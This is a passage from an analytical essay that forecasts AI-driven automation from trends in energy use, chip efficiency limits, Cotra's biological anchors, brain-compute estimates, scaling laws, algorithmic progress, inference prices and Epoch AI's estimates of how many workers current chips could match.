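The chip industry made a similar calculation before the AI boom. The Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), an American research consortium, worked with the industry's US trade association on a ten-year research plan. SRC's *Interim Report for the Decadal Plan for Semiconductors* (2020) states that the energy use of general-purpose computing doubles about every three years, while the world's energy production grows about 2% a year. In *Decadal Plan for Semiconductors* (2021), SRC's chief scientist, Zhirnov, warned that computing would need more energy by 2040 than the world was expected to produce.

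People also cite SRC for a nearer date, the early 2030s, when computing would use about a tenth of the world's energy production. This figure is a physicist's reading of SRC's chart. *The need for energy-efficient computing* (Natelson, 2022) adds that a tenth of all energy would be about 40% of all electricity. The two dates are consistent, because at SRC's growth rates computing's share of energy rises by about 24% a year and takes 11 years to go from 10% to 100%.

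SRC expected energy use to rise even though chips were becoming more efficient, partly because of a pattern it found in processors since 1971. In these processors, the number of instructions per second grows as the two-thirds power of the number of bits switched, so carrying out four times as many instructions requires switching eight times as many bits (8^(2/3) = 4). SRC admitted that nobody clearly understood why the pattern holds. It is a poor guide to AI chips, because GPUs and other specialised chips do the same work with fewer switches, as a later speaker explained at the webinar where Zhirnov presented the plan.

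The plan's purpose was to get research money. SRC and the Semiconductor Industry Association asked the US government for an extra $3.4 billion a year throughout the 2020s, which would have tripled federal spending on semiconductor research. They wanted $750 million of that each year to go to finding ways of computing that are a million times as energy-efficient. The association still argues this way. Its *Grand Challenge R&D Priorities for U.S. Government Semiconductor Investments* (2025) cites a projection that data centres will need more than 160 gigawatts by 2030 and concludes that chips must use less power.

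SRC warned that unless efficiency improved radically, "market dynamics" would limit the growth of computing power and flatten the energy curve. It did not expect computers to use up the world's energy. The argument about automation extends a similar curve on the assumption that exponential growth will continue.

The projection now looks too high. At SRC's growth rates, computing would have had to use about 9% of the world's electricity in 2025 to reach 40% in 2032. Evans and Nam give 788 terawatt-hours for data centres in 2025, or 2% of all electricity. SRC also counted computers outside data centres, such as phones and laptops, but these would have to use more than three times as much electricity as all data centres to make up the difference, which is unlikely. SRC's growth rate was closer. It had computing's electricity use doubling every three years, or growing 26% a year, and data centres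 used 20% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024.

According to SLAC's *Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades* (2024), about a US Department of Energy initiative, semiconductors could consume nearly 20% of the world's energy production by 2030. Even if this includes the two-thirds of fuel energy that power stations lose as heat, the remaining electricity would be about 14 times what data centres used in 2025.

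### DNV's forecast for 2040

The Norwegian company DNV, which advises the energy industry, expects computing to use much less energy. Its *Chart of the month* (2026) projects that data centres will use 5% of the world's electricity in 2040, 3% for AI and 2% for everything else. SRC compared computing with energy of every kind, but its projection converts to about 40% of electricity by the early 2030s, eight times DNV's share and several years sooner. DNV leaves out computers outside data centres, which explains only a small part of the gap.

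DNV's forecast implies that AI compute will grow slowly. If the world's electricity use keeps growing 2.8% a year, as it did in 2025, the 3% share that DNV forecasts for AI in 2040 will average about 165 gigawatts, 5.5 times the 2025 figure of 30 gigawatts. DNV also expects computation per unit of energy to keep doubling every three years, a 32-fold increase over fifteen years. Computing power would then grow about 176-fold (5.5 × 32), or 1.4× a year, barely faster than the slowest of the three rates.

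DNV's 3% projection seems too low. McKinsey expects AI data centres to need 156 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, close to DNV's figure for 2040, though data centres use less than their full capacity on average. Ostrovsky (2026) writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that AI data centres in the US alone could reach 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if current trends continue. DNV assumes that shortages of computing power and energy, and difficulties in integrating AI, will slow AI's uptake and make its growth linear instead of exponential. Someone who doubts this assumption has little reason to trust the projection.

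Forecasters do not even agree on how much electricity data centres use now. The IEA puts it at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and expects 950 by 2030, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. Evans and Nam report 788 terawatt-hours for 2025, over 60% more than the IEA's figure. The IEA also considers a higher path possible after 2030 if investment relieves bottlenecks in chips and energy equipment.

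### The physical limits of chips

Energy efficiency cannot improve by 40% a year forever. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

*E* ≥ *k* × *T* × ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and *T* is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for one 16-bit operation, more than 200 million times as much.

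Most of that gap is out of reach for ordinary chips. An operation involves many bits, and a transistor that used only the minimum energy would make constant errors. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how much better chips could get with CMOS, the technology behind nearly all of today's processors. They added up the two largest energy costs of an operation:

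energy = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

The first part is the energy used to switch transistors. Ho and colleagues assumed that one 4-bit operation needs between 30 and 3,000 switches, each using at least ten times Landauer's minimum. The second part is the energy used to charge the wires between transistors. Shorter wires and lower voltages reduce it, but at very low voltages a transistor's "on" and "off" states become hard to tell apart. With every quantity in the middle of its range, each part comes to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, so improving only the transistors would at most halve the total.

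After sampling the full ranges, Ho and colleagues estimated a limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Multiplying numbers that are four times as long takes roughly 16 times as much energy, so this is equivalent to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times as many as an H100 achieves. One standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, so the range within one standard deviation is about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

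At 40% a year, a 207-fold improvement takes about 16 years. The H100 came out in 2022, so chips would reach the limit around 2038, or between 2033 and 2043 within one standard deviation. The Department of Energy's initiative aims for a 1,000-fold improvement in twenty years, which Kaarsberg, Ahmed and colleagues express as a doubling every two years in their description of its roadmap. Ordinary chips could meet this goal only if the true limit is near the top of Ho and colleagues' range.

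The energy efficiency of CMOS chips can improve at most about 207-fold. This limit hardly affects the ten-year example, because improving by 40% a year for ten years gives only a 29-fold gain. Over twenty years, it rules out the middle case for CMOS chips. Computing power would grow 11 million-fold by 2045, so even at the efficiency limit AI would need about 1,600 terawatts, more than 80 times the world's current energy supply.

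A more realistic upper bound on growth can be calculated from assumed limits on electricity and chip efficiency in 2045. Suppose AI that year gets a tenth of the electricity the world uses today and runs on chips at the efficiency limit. It would have about 12 times as much electricity as in 2025 and 207 times the efficiency, which gives about 2,500 times the computing power. That is average growth of 1.48× a year. Even if AI got all of today's electricity, the average would be only 1.66×.

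New kinds of hardware could get around these limits. Ho and colleagues left out reversible computing, which recovers most of the energy that ordinary chips lose as heat, as well as analogue and optical computing. SRC's goal of a million-fold improvement would need hardware of this kind. But anyone who projects today's growth rates to 2045 is relying on a technology that does not yet exist at scale.

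### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), written for the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the fullest attempt to estimate a date for advanced AI from long-range hardware trends. TAI stands for *transformative AI*, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra's model compares the compute needed to train such a system with the compute that someone could afford, to estimate the year when training one becomes affordable.

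Nobody knows how much compute transformative AI needs, so Cotra based her estimates on biology. Most of them start from an estimate of the human brain's computing power. She gave each comparison, or *anchor*, a probability:

| Anchor | What the training would resemble | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | what a brain computes while a person grows up | 5% |
| Short horizon | training a brain-sized model on tasks of seconds or minutes | 20% |
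| Medium horizon | the same, with tasks of hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | the same, with tasks of weeks or years | 15% |
| Genome | training a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | everything animal brains have computed since they first evolved | 10% |

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report "Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors" estimates how much compute it would take to train transformative AI. The lifetime anchor starts from about 10²⁴ FLOP and the evolution anchor from about 10⁴¹, and the middle of her overall distribution is roughly 10³⁵ FLOP with the algorithms of 2020. Some estimates also depend on the horizon, which is how long an attempt runs before the model can learn from its outcome. If each attempt takes a week instead of a minute, every lesson takes far more compute. Cotra kept the remaining 10% of her probability for the possibility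 that none of the anchors would be enough.

Three trends then bring the date closer. Better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years. Computing power per dollar starts at about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and doubles every two and a half years. The largest budget for a training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years until it hits 1% of US GDP.

A simplified version using only the middle requirement shows how the curves cross. It assumes that better algorithms halve the requirement every three years and that US GDP grows 3% a year.

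| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget | Largest affordable run | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| 2030 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | $5.7 billion | 9 × 10²⁷ | 10³⁴ |
| 2040 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | $180 billion | 5 × 10³⁰ | 10³³ |
| 2050 | 4.1 × 10²⁰ | $500 billion | 2 × 10³² | 10³² |

The largest affordable training run exceeds the required amount of computation in the late 2040s. Cotra's full model, which combines all the anchors, gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050.

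The date depends relatively little on the requirement, because exponential growth covers each factor of ten in a few years. If training takes 10³⁰ FLOP instead of 10³⁵, the curves cross around 2033. If it takes 10⁴¹, eleven orders of magnitude more than 10³⁰, they cross about four decades later, in the mid-2070s.

The price of electricity is another reason to doubt the date for 10⁴¹ FLOP. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, chips at Ho and colleagues' limit would perform about 10²² operations per dollar of electricity, even if the chips were free. Cotra's price trend reaches that level around 2062. The limit therefore has little effect on her median date, but a forecast for the 2070s needs either much cheaper electricity or a new kind of chip.

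### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for warning about advanced AI, rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. The brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but nobody would predict the arrival of advanced AI by asking when computers will use 20 watts.

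Yudkowsky also pointed to an earlier forecast that had failed. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power, extended the hardware trend and predicted that supercomputers would match it by 2010. Yudkowsky expected advanced AI to come from methods that nobody had yet invented, so he saw little value in calculating how much computing power it would need with the methods of 2020. He thought it would probably arrive before 2050. He also suspected that Cotra's date partly reflected forecasters' habit of putting advanced AI about thirty years away, jokingly known as "Platt's law".

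Later that month, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra's framework is most useful as a rough upper bound on when transformative AI will arrive. On this reading, AI doesn't have to work like a brain. If enough compute would produce transformative AI even with known methods, a better method could only bring the date forward.

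The reply defends the report well, but only as a rough upper bound, which is a weaker claim than a median date. It also depends on Cotra's assumption that known methods would work with enough compute. Someone who thinks AI lacks an essential idea that might take a century to find has no reason to accept 2050 even as a rough upper bound. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against the anchors themselves, since Moravec's hardware forecast was roughly right and human-level AI still did not arrive in 2010.

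### Cotra's revisions

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised its probability by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She now thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough, because it could speed up the remaining progress. She also thought it more likely that training on short tasks would suffice, and she had seen language models keep improving with scale. In a published discussion in November 2023, she gave a median of 13 years, or about 2036, until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Although this milestone is somewhat different, her forecasts had gone from 30 years away to 18 and then 13, so Platt's law does not describe them well.

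Cotra's hardware forecast for 2025 was close. She expected $1 billion to buy about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP that year, and xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10²⁶. But her forecast of spending growth after 2025 has started to look slow. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training costs are rising 3.5× a year, whereas Cotra expected about 1.4×. If costs grew 3.5× a year from $1 billion in 2025, they would reach 1% of US GDP (now about $300 billion) around 2030. In her model, they reach that share in the early 2040s.

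Over two years, Cotra's median forecast shifted by ten years, mostly because she changed her mind about what AI would have to do and how much training it would take. A perfect hardware forecast in 2020 would not have prevented that revision.

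## From computing power to capable AI

Cheaper and more plentiful computing power leads to automation only if it leads to more capable AI. Forecasters first tried to connect computing power to AI capability by comparing computers with the human brain. Since about 2020, most of them have instead measured how AI systems improve as developers use more computing power.

### Brain comparisons

The roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 forecast Yudkowsky criticised, set out his method in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He began with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs did a similar job:

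1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 100 × 10, or 10⁹ instructions per second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 10¹⁴.

As a check, Moravec used Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had just beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. When it played chess, it had computing power equivalent to about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about the same fraction of his brainpower to chess. Moravec predicted that home computers would reach 10¹⁴ instructions per second before 2030.

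The inventor Ray Kurzweil counted connections between brain cells instead. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023, and as much as all human brains combined around 2049. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how he used such totals to predict that the "Singularity", a transformation of human life by machine intelligence, would come in 2045.

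Moravec's hardware forecast was the better of the two. At Epoch AI's price for Nvidia's B300, $1,000 buys about 6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. If an instruction counts as one FLOP, that is more than half of what Moravec expected by 2030, but only about 1/350 of Kurzweil's figure for 2023. Moravec had lost some confidence by 2009, when he thought computers would need another 20 to 30 years to close the gap (Grace 2015).

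Kevin Drum also used a brain comparison to date the arrival of machines that can do human work. The trouble with all such dates is that nobody knows how much computing power a brain is worth. The roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 can do 2 × 10²² FLOP/s. At 10 to 50 petaFLOP/s per brain (a petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s), a range around Kurzweil's figure, they match only 0.4 to 2 million brains. Other estimates give very different results:

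| Estimate | FLOP/s per brain | Brains matched by 20 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | 200 million |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1 million |
| Kurzweil, 2005, with detailed neurons | 10¹⁹ | 2,000 |
| Carlsmith, best guess | 10¹⁵ | 20 million |
| Carlsmith, main range | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 200,000 to 2 billion |

Kurzweil's higher figure, from *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book, is for a simulation that captures how each neuron responds to its inputs. The last two rows come from *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), which summarises research that Cotra used for her own report. Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts, assumed that a neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, far below Kurzweil's 200 calculations. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections, that makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second, and he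 allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each. He thought it unlikely, but possible, that a brain's work needs more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith also found a problem with Moravec's starting point. The retina does much more than detect edges and movement; for example, it can anticipate motion and adapt to different light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output use perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives an estimate of 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

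Fast growth makes such uncertainty matter less for the date, as in Cotra's model, and Kurzweil made the same point about his own estimate. If the stock of AI chips keeps growing 2.6× a year, the low and high ends of Carlsmith's main range are about a decade of growth apart. But this only helps estimate when the hardware will be available.

### Hardware without software

Both men knew hardware was not enough. Kurzweil called it "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and expected engineers to get the software by scanning a brain and copying its design. Progress on this has been slow. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes a simulation of a fruit fly's brain, with about 127,000 neurons, that correctly predicted 91% of 164 experimental results. A human brain has almost a million times as many neurons. The same project's summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*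 (2025), names the lack of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

Moravec thought that software would follow hardware. He pointed out that AI programs ran on computers of about one million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990, when the field made little progress, and that reading, speech recognition and self-driving improved once researchers got faster machines. In a discussion on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked which researchers he meant. Hanson noted that if progress depends on the typical researcher's computer, giving a few researchers supercomputers and firing the rest would speed it up. AI companies have since given a few researchers supercomputers, with considerable success.

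The systems that came out of it do not match Moravec's or Kurzweil's calculations. Llama 3.1 405B takes about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP to produce a token (two for each parameter), so it can write 20 tokens a second on 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. That is a sixth of Moravec's figure and less than a thousandth of Kurzweil's, for fluent text at several times the speed of a human writer. Meta, however, trained the model with about 40 times the compute of Cotra's lifetime anchor. A single figure for the brain therefore does not predict how much compute a machine needs to learn a job or to do it.

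### Scaling laws

It is more informative to train many AI models and measure what extra compute does. Researchers usually track a model's *loss*, its average error in predicting the next token of a text. As training compute rises, the loss of well-designed language models falls along a power law:

loss = *E* + *k* × *C*^(−α)

*C* is the training compute. *E* is the error that no amount of compute can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers find *k* and α by fitting the curve to their results. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) use 1.9 for *E* in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Suppose a model's avoidable error is 0.4 and α is 0.15, a round number that is about right for language models.

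| Training compute | Avoidable error | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.40 | 2.30 |
| 100× | 0.20 | 2.10 |
| 10,000× | 0.10 | 2.00 |

Halving the avoidable error requires about a hundred times as much compute (2^(1/0.15) ≈ 100), and even a 10% reduction requires twice as much. At the recent growth rate of 5× a year, a hundredfold increase takes just under three years, while at 2.5× a year it would take about five.

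Using 100 times the compute lowers the total loss by only 9%, but this is a large improvement in prediction because loss is logarithmic. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Over a passage of 100 tokens, a fall of 0.2 per token adds up to 20, so the better model assigns the real passage a probability e²⁰, or almost 500 million, times as high. To improve that much, a model has to account for things that matter only occasionally, such as whether a character in a story could know a fact or whether a line of code contradicts an earlier one.

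Small improvements also add up in long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 13% of such tasks (0.98¹⁰⁰). At 99% it finishes 37%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. On a test that counts only finished tasks, the ability seems to appear suddenly, although the error rate fell smoothly. In real tasks, a mistake often does less harm, because an agent can notice and fix it.

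A scaling law predicts a model's loss but not which abilities it will have. To forecast those, researchers need a measure of capability that also changes smoothly with compute. One candidate is the *time horizon* from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is how long people take to do the software tasks that AI agents complete in half of their attempts. Between 2019 and 2025, it doubled about every seven months.

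Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tested whether the time horizon follows a power law too. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model families because the models within each family share the same algorithms and differ mainly in training compute. On logarithmic scales the points lay close to straight lines that flattened a little at the top, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups. Correcting for large models trained on too little data for their size raised the share to 95%. This is good evidence that compute by itself makes agents more capable, though it comes from only two families, and the researchers inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks.

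### Effective compute

Developers also keep finding ways to get more out of the same hardware. *Effective compute* combines both kinds of progress:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a new method achieves the same result with a third of the operations, 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute counts as 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute. When training compute grows 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3×, effective compute grows 15×. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, extrapolated the growth of effective compute in his case for urgent government action.

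Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure than chips. According to Epoch AI's best-known estimate, language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, a gain of roughly 2.5 times a year. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, gave an example in a 2024 episode of the podcast AXRP, *37 - Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*. OpenAI's GPT-2 cost perhaps $100,000 to train in 2019, and five years later the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained an equivalent model for about $700. The cost fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, partly because hardware became cheaper.

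Newer estimates are mostly higher but vary widely. Bengio and colleagues give 2× to 6× a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites about 6× for modern models, and the estimates collected in *The Closing Window* (2026) range from 3× to 60×. Looking for models that match an older one with less compute has not settled the question. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried this and got estimates from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×, and it calls the method quite unreliable.

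Gundlach and colleagues found a reason for some of the confusion. They removed innovations one at a time from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute the model needed without each one. Most innovations saved less than half the compute. All of them together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer used in today's language models, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

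Most of the gap between 7.9 and 22,000 appears only in large models. In another experiment, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the researchers lowered the target loss. Extrapolated to large training runs, their results account for a factor of 3,360 out of the 22,000. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that comes from the Transformer and the discovery that developers had been making models too large for their training data.

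So compute and algorithms are not independent sources of progress. A method that helps only at large scale is of little use to someone without the chips, and some apparent progress in algorithms comes from larger training runs. The simple product in the formula can therefore mislead. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that if algorithms help more at larger scale, scaling laws show only the effect of compute, and an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency may matter more or less.

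### Large models and small ones

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who used to lead the research lab of the AI company Cohere, is one of the best-known critics of scaling. She argues that training compute is becoming a poor guide to capability because newer small models often beat older ones many times their size.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) supports her claim about small models. It finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. At 5× a year, training compute takes about two and a half years to grow that much. The paper also finds that technical progress has its largest effects below the frontier, where it lets developers reproduce existing abilities with less compute.

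For the best models, however, the study attributes a factor of nearly 5,000 to training compute and a factor of 7.5 to algorithmic improvements that all developers share. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for about 81% of the two combined. Hooker's point is therefore a strong objection to laws that classify models by training compute, because a small model can soon do what a regulated one does. It is a weaker objection to the argument about automation, which is about what the best models will be able to do. But the study's estimate may credit compute with some gains that came from better data or from training techniques only a few companies know.

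### The price of a given score

For someone deciding whether to use AI, the price of the result matters more than the number of operations. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

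The rate depends on the task and on how new the ability is:

| What Roodman and Bye measured | Fall in cost per year |
|---|---|
| All benchmarks | 13× |
| Mathematics | 16–19× |
| Games | 7–10× |
| A score that a model has only just reached | 75× |
| The same score two years later | 4.7× |

They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. If so, part of the initial fall in price comes from shrinking profit margins.

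Algorithmic progress explains only part of the 13× annual fall in price. AI chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar each year, and algorithms improve perhaps 3× to 6×, which together would lower prices by 4.5× to 9×. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) names two other causes besides pricing. Developers train small models on the output of large ones, and for much longer than would be efficient if training were the only cost. Both practices make a model cheaper to run but use more compute in training. Using ten to a hundred times as much training compute cuts the cost of inference about tenfold. Some of the fall in price therefore comes from shifting costs from users to developers.

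### Compute spent on each answer

Bengio and colleagues report that larger training runs still help, but that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, such as letting reasoning systems use more compute on each answer.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks this changes the economics of AI. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post about the debate, summarises his argument. A company pays for training once and spreads the cost over all its users, but it pays for inference each time the model is used. If harder problems need ever more inference, each new ability has a high running cost that does not fall as users are added. Epoch AI replied that the cost of inference at a given level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, so the high cost does not last.

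The reply is convincing for any one ability. Suppose a new model needs 100 times as much compute as an affordable one to do a job. At 13× a year, the extra cost disappears in 1.8 years, and at the slower 4.7× in three. But customers may not wait for an existing ability to become cheap. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) analysed more than 21,000 posted prices and found that quality-adjusted prices fell by about half each year. The price per completed task stopped falling, however, because reasoning models' token use rose faster than token prices fell.

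Zhu's result is compatible with the 13× estimate. Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, while Zhu's price per task also reflects the switch to models that use longer reasoning. However, Zhu's index is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Excluding those that may have been in the models' training data changes its yearly rate of 0.73 log points by 0.49 log points.

The gap between the two figures means that jobs last year's models can do should quickly become cheap to automate, but jobs that need the newest models may stay expensive for as long as each improvement depends on longer reasoning.

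### If compute slows down

Suppose money, electricity or chips do run short. Whitfill and colleagues wrote down a model of what would happen to time horizons:

growth of horizon = *s* × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

Here *s* is how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute, and growth is measured in logarithms. The key assumption is that better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. If compute for experiments grows half as fast, algorithmic efficiency and the horizon also grow half as fast.

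If compute growth fell from 5× a year to 2.2× (√5), which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, horizons would double every 14 months instead of every seven. If algorithms kept improving at 3× a year regardless, the doubling time would rise only to about 10 months. Much of the disagreement about a slowdown is over which of these estimates is closer to the truth.

Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. They projected that agents able to complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More ambitious milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

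The forecast depends on data that ends in 2025, and that data cannot prove the key assumption. Compute and time horizons both grew steadily, but so did much else. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites growth of about 140% a year in AI company staff since ChatGPT, so the same history would also fit a theory in which researchers' ideas drive algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI does the research and improves itself without more hardware.

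*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* measures the AI research workforce as inference compute multiplied by an adjustment for how capable each AI researcher is. The workforce could therefore grow as models improved, even with a fixed number of chips. Whether progress then sped up or stalled would depend on how quickly good ideas become harder to find and how many experiments the AI researchers need to test them.

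### Benchmark scores and real work

Benchmark scores have been fairly predictable so far. Around the beginning of 2025, 421 people, most of them with some experience in AI, forecast the best scores at the end of the year. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the results:

| Benchmark | Starting score | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
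| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Forecasters who expected rapid AI progress were about right on three of the five benchmarks and underestimated progress on Cybench and OSWorld. They were less accurate about real-world effects. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

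High benchmark scores still do not guarantee that a model can do a particular job. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the two at the top of its index of benchmark results, on real tasks from its staff's work. According to *Our latest work*, none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

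## From capable AI to automated work

In its May 2026 article on a coming compute crunch, Epoch AI estimated how much text the world's main AI chips could produce if they all ran one capable model. This estimate is a starting point for working out how many workers AI could replace.

### How many workers the chips could match

The model was Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot lets anyone download. It does about as well on Epoch AI's index as OpenAI's GPT-5 did in August 2025. Epoch AI imagined it running on every GB200 and GB300 chip that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, or about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

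A rack of chips can calculate and move data in and out of memory at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long a set of requests takes. Suppose a GB200 rack handles *B* requests together, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. In milliseconds:

time = the larger of 1.5 × *B* and 869 + 0.5 × *B*

Most of the 869 milliseconds is spent reading the model's parameters from memory once per output token. All the requests share this time, so a rack produces more tokens per second as it handles more requests, until *B* reaches 869. Beyond that, calculation speed limits output, and the rack produces 1,000 tokens every 1.5 milliseconds, or about 670,000 a second. After fitting its model to 111 real test runs, Epoch AI lowered the figure to 400,000. At that rate, the 27,000 GB200 racks could produce almost 11 billion tokens a second, and the GB300 racks would bring the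 total to 20 billion.

Longer inputs reduce this sharply. The last column converts the output into worker-equivalents, assuming a person thinks at ten words, or about 13 tokens, per second.

| Input per 1,000 tokens of output | Output tokens per second | Worker-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 1.5 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 460 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 38 million |

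Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow 3.4× a year. At that pace, even the lowest figure would pass the world's workforce of about 3.6 billion people in late 2029.

Demand seems to be growing faster still. The number of tokens Google processes has risen about tenfold in a year, as has an estimate for all providers combined. Epoch AI also calculated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used as much as those at Meta or Apple, together they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. The chips could have difficulty supplying the upper end of that range when inputs are long. Epoch AI expects a shortage to make large models more expensive and push everyday users towards smaller ones.

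The worker-equivalents are much less certain than the token counts. They assume that a worker thinks 15 times as fast as someone typing 40 words a minute, so using typing speed instead would multiply every figure by 15. Chips can also run 168 hours a week instead of 40, which would multiply the figures by about four again. Using a better model would reduce them. GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per token as Kimi K2.6, and Epoch AI guesses that about half of its price is profit. If so, GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much to run, and the same chips could support only about a quarter as many workers.

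A more serious problem is that a system can produce text quickly without finishing work. At 13 tokens a second, one worker-equivalent produces about 1.1 million tokens a day. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's employees already use about 1 million output tokens a day each, so by this measure Meta would have almost one artificial worker for every human one. Some Apple engineers can reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which would buy about 25 million from Kimi K2.6. That is the daily output of 22 worker-equivalents, but such an engineer is unlikely to do the work of 22 extra people. Many of the tokens go into reasoning, failed attempts and drafts that nobody uses.

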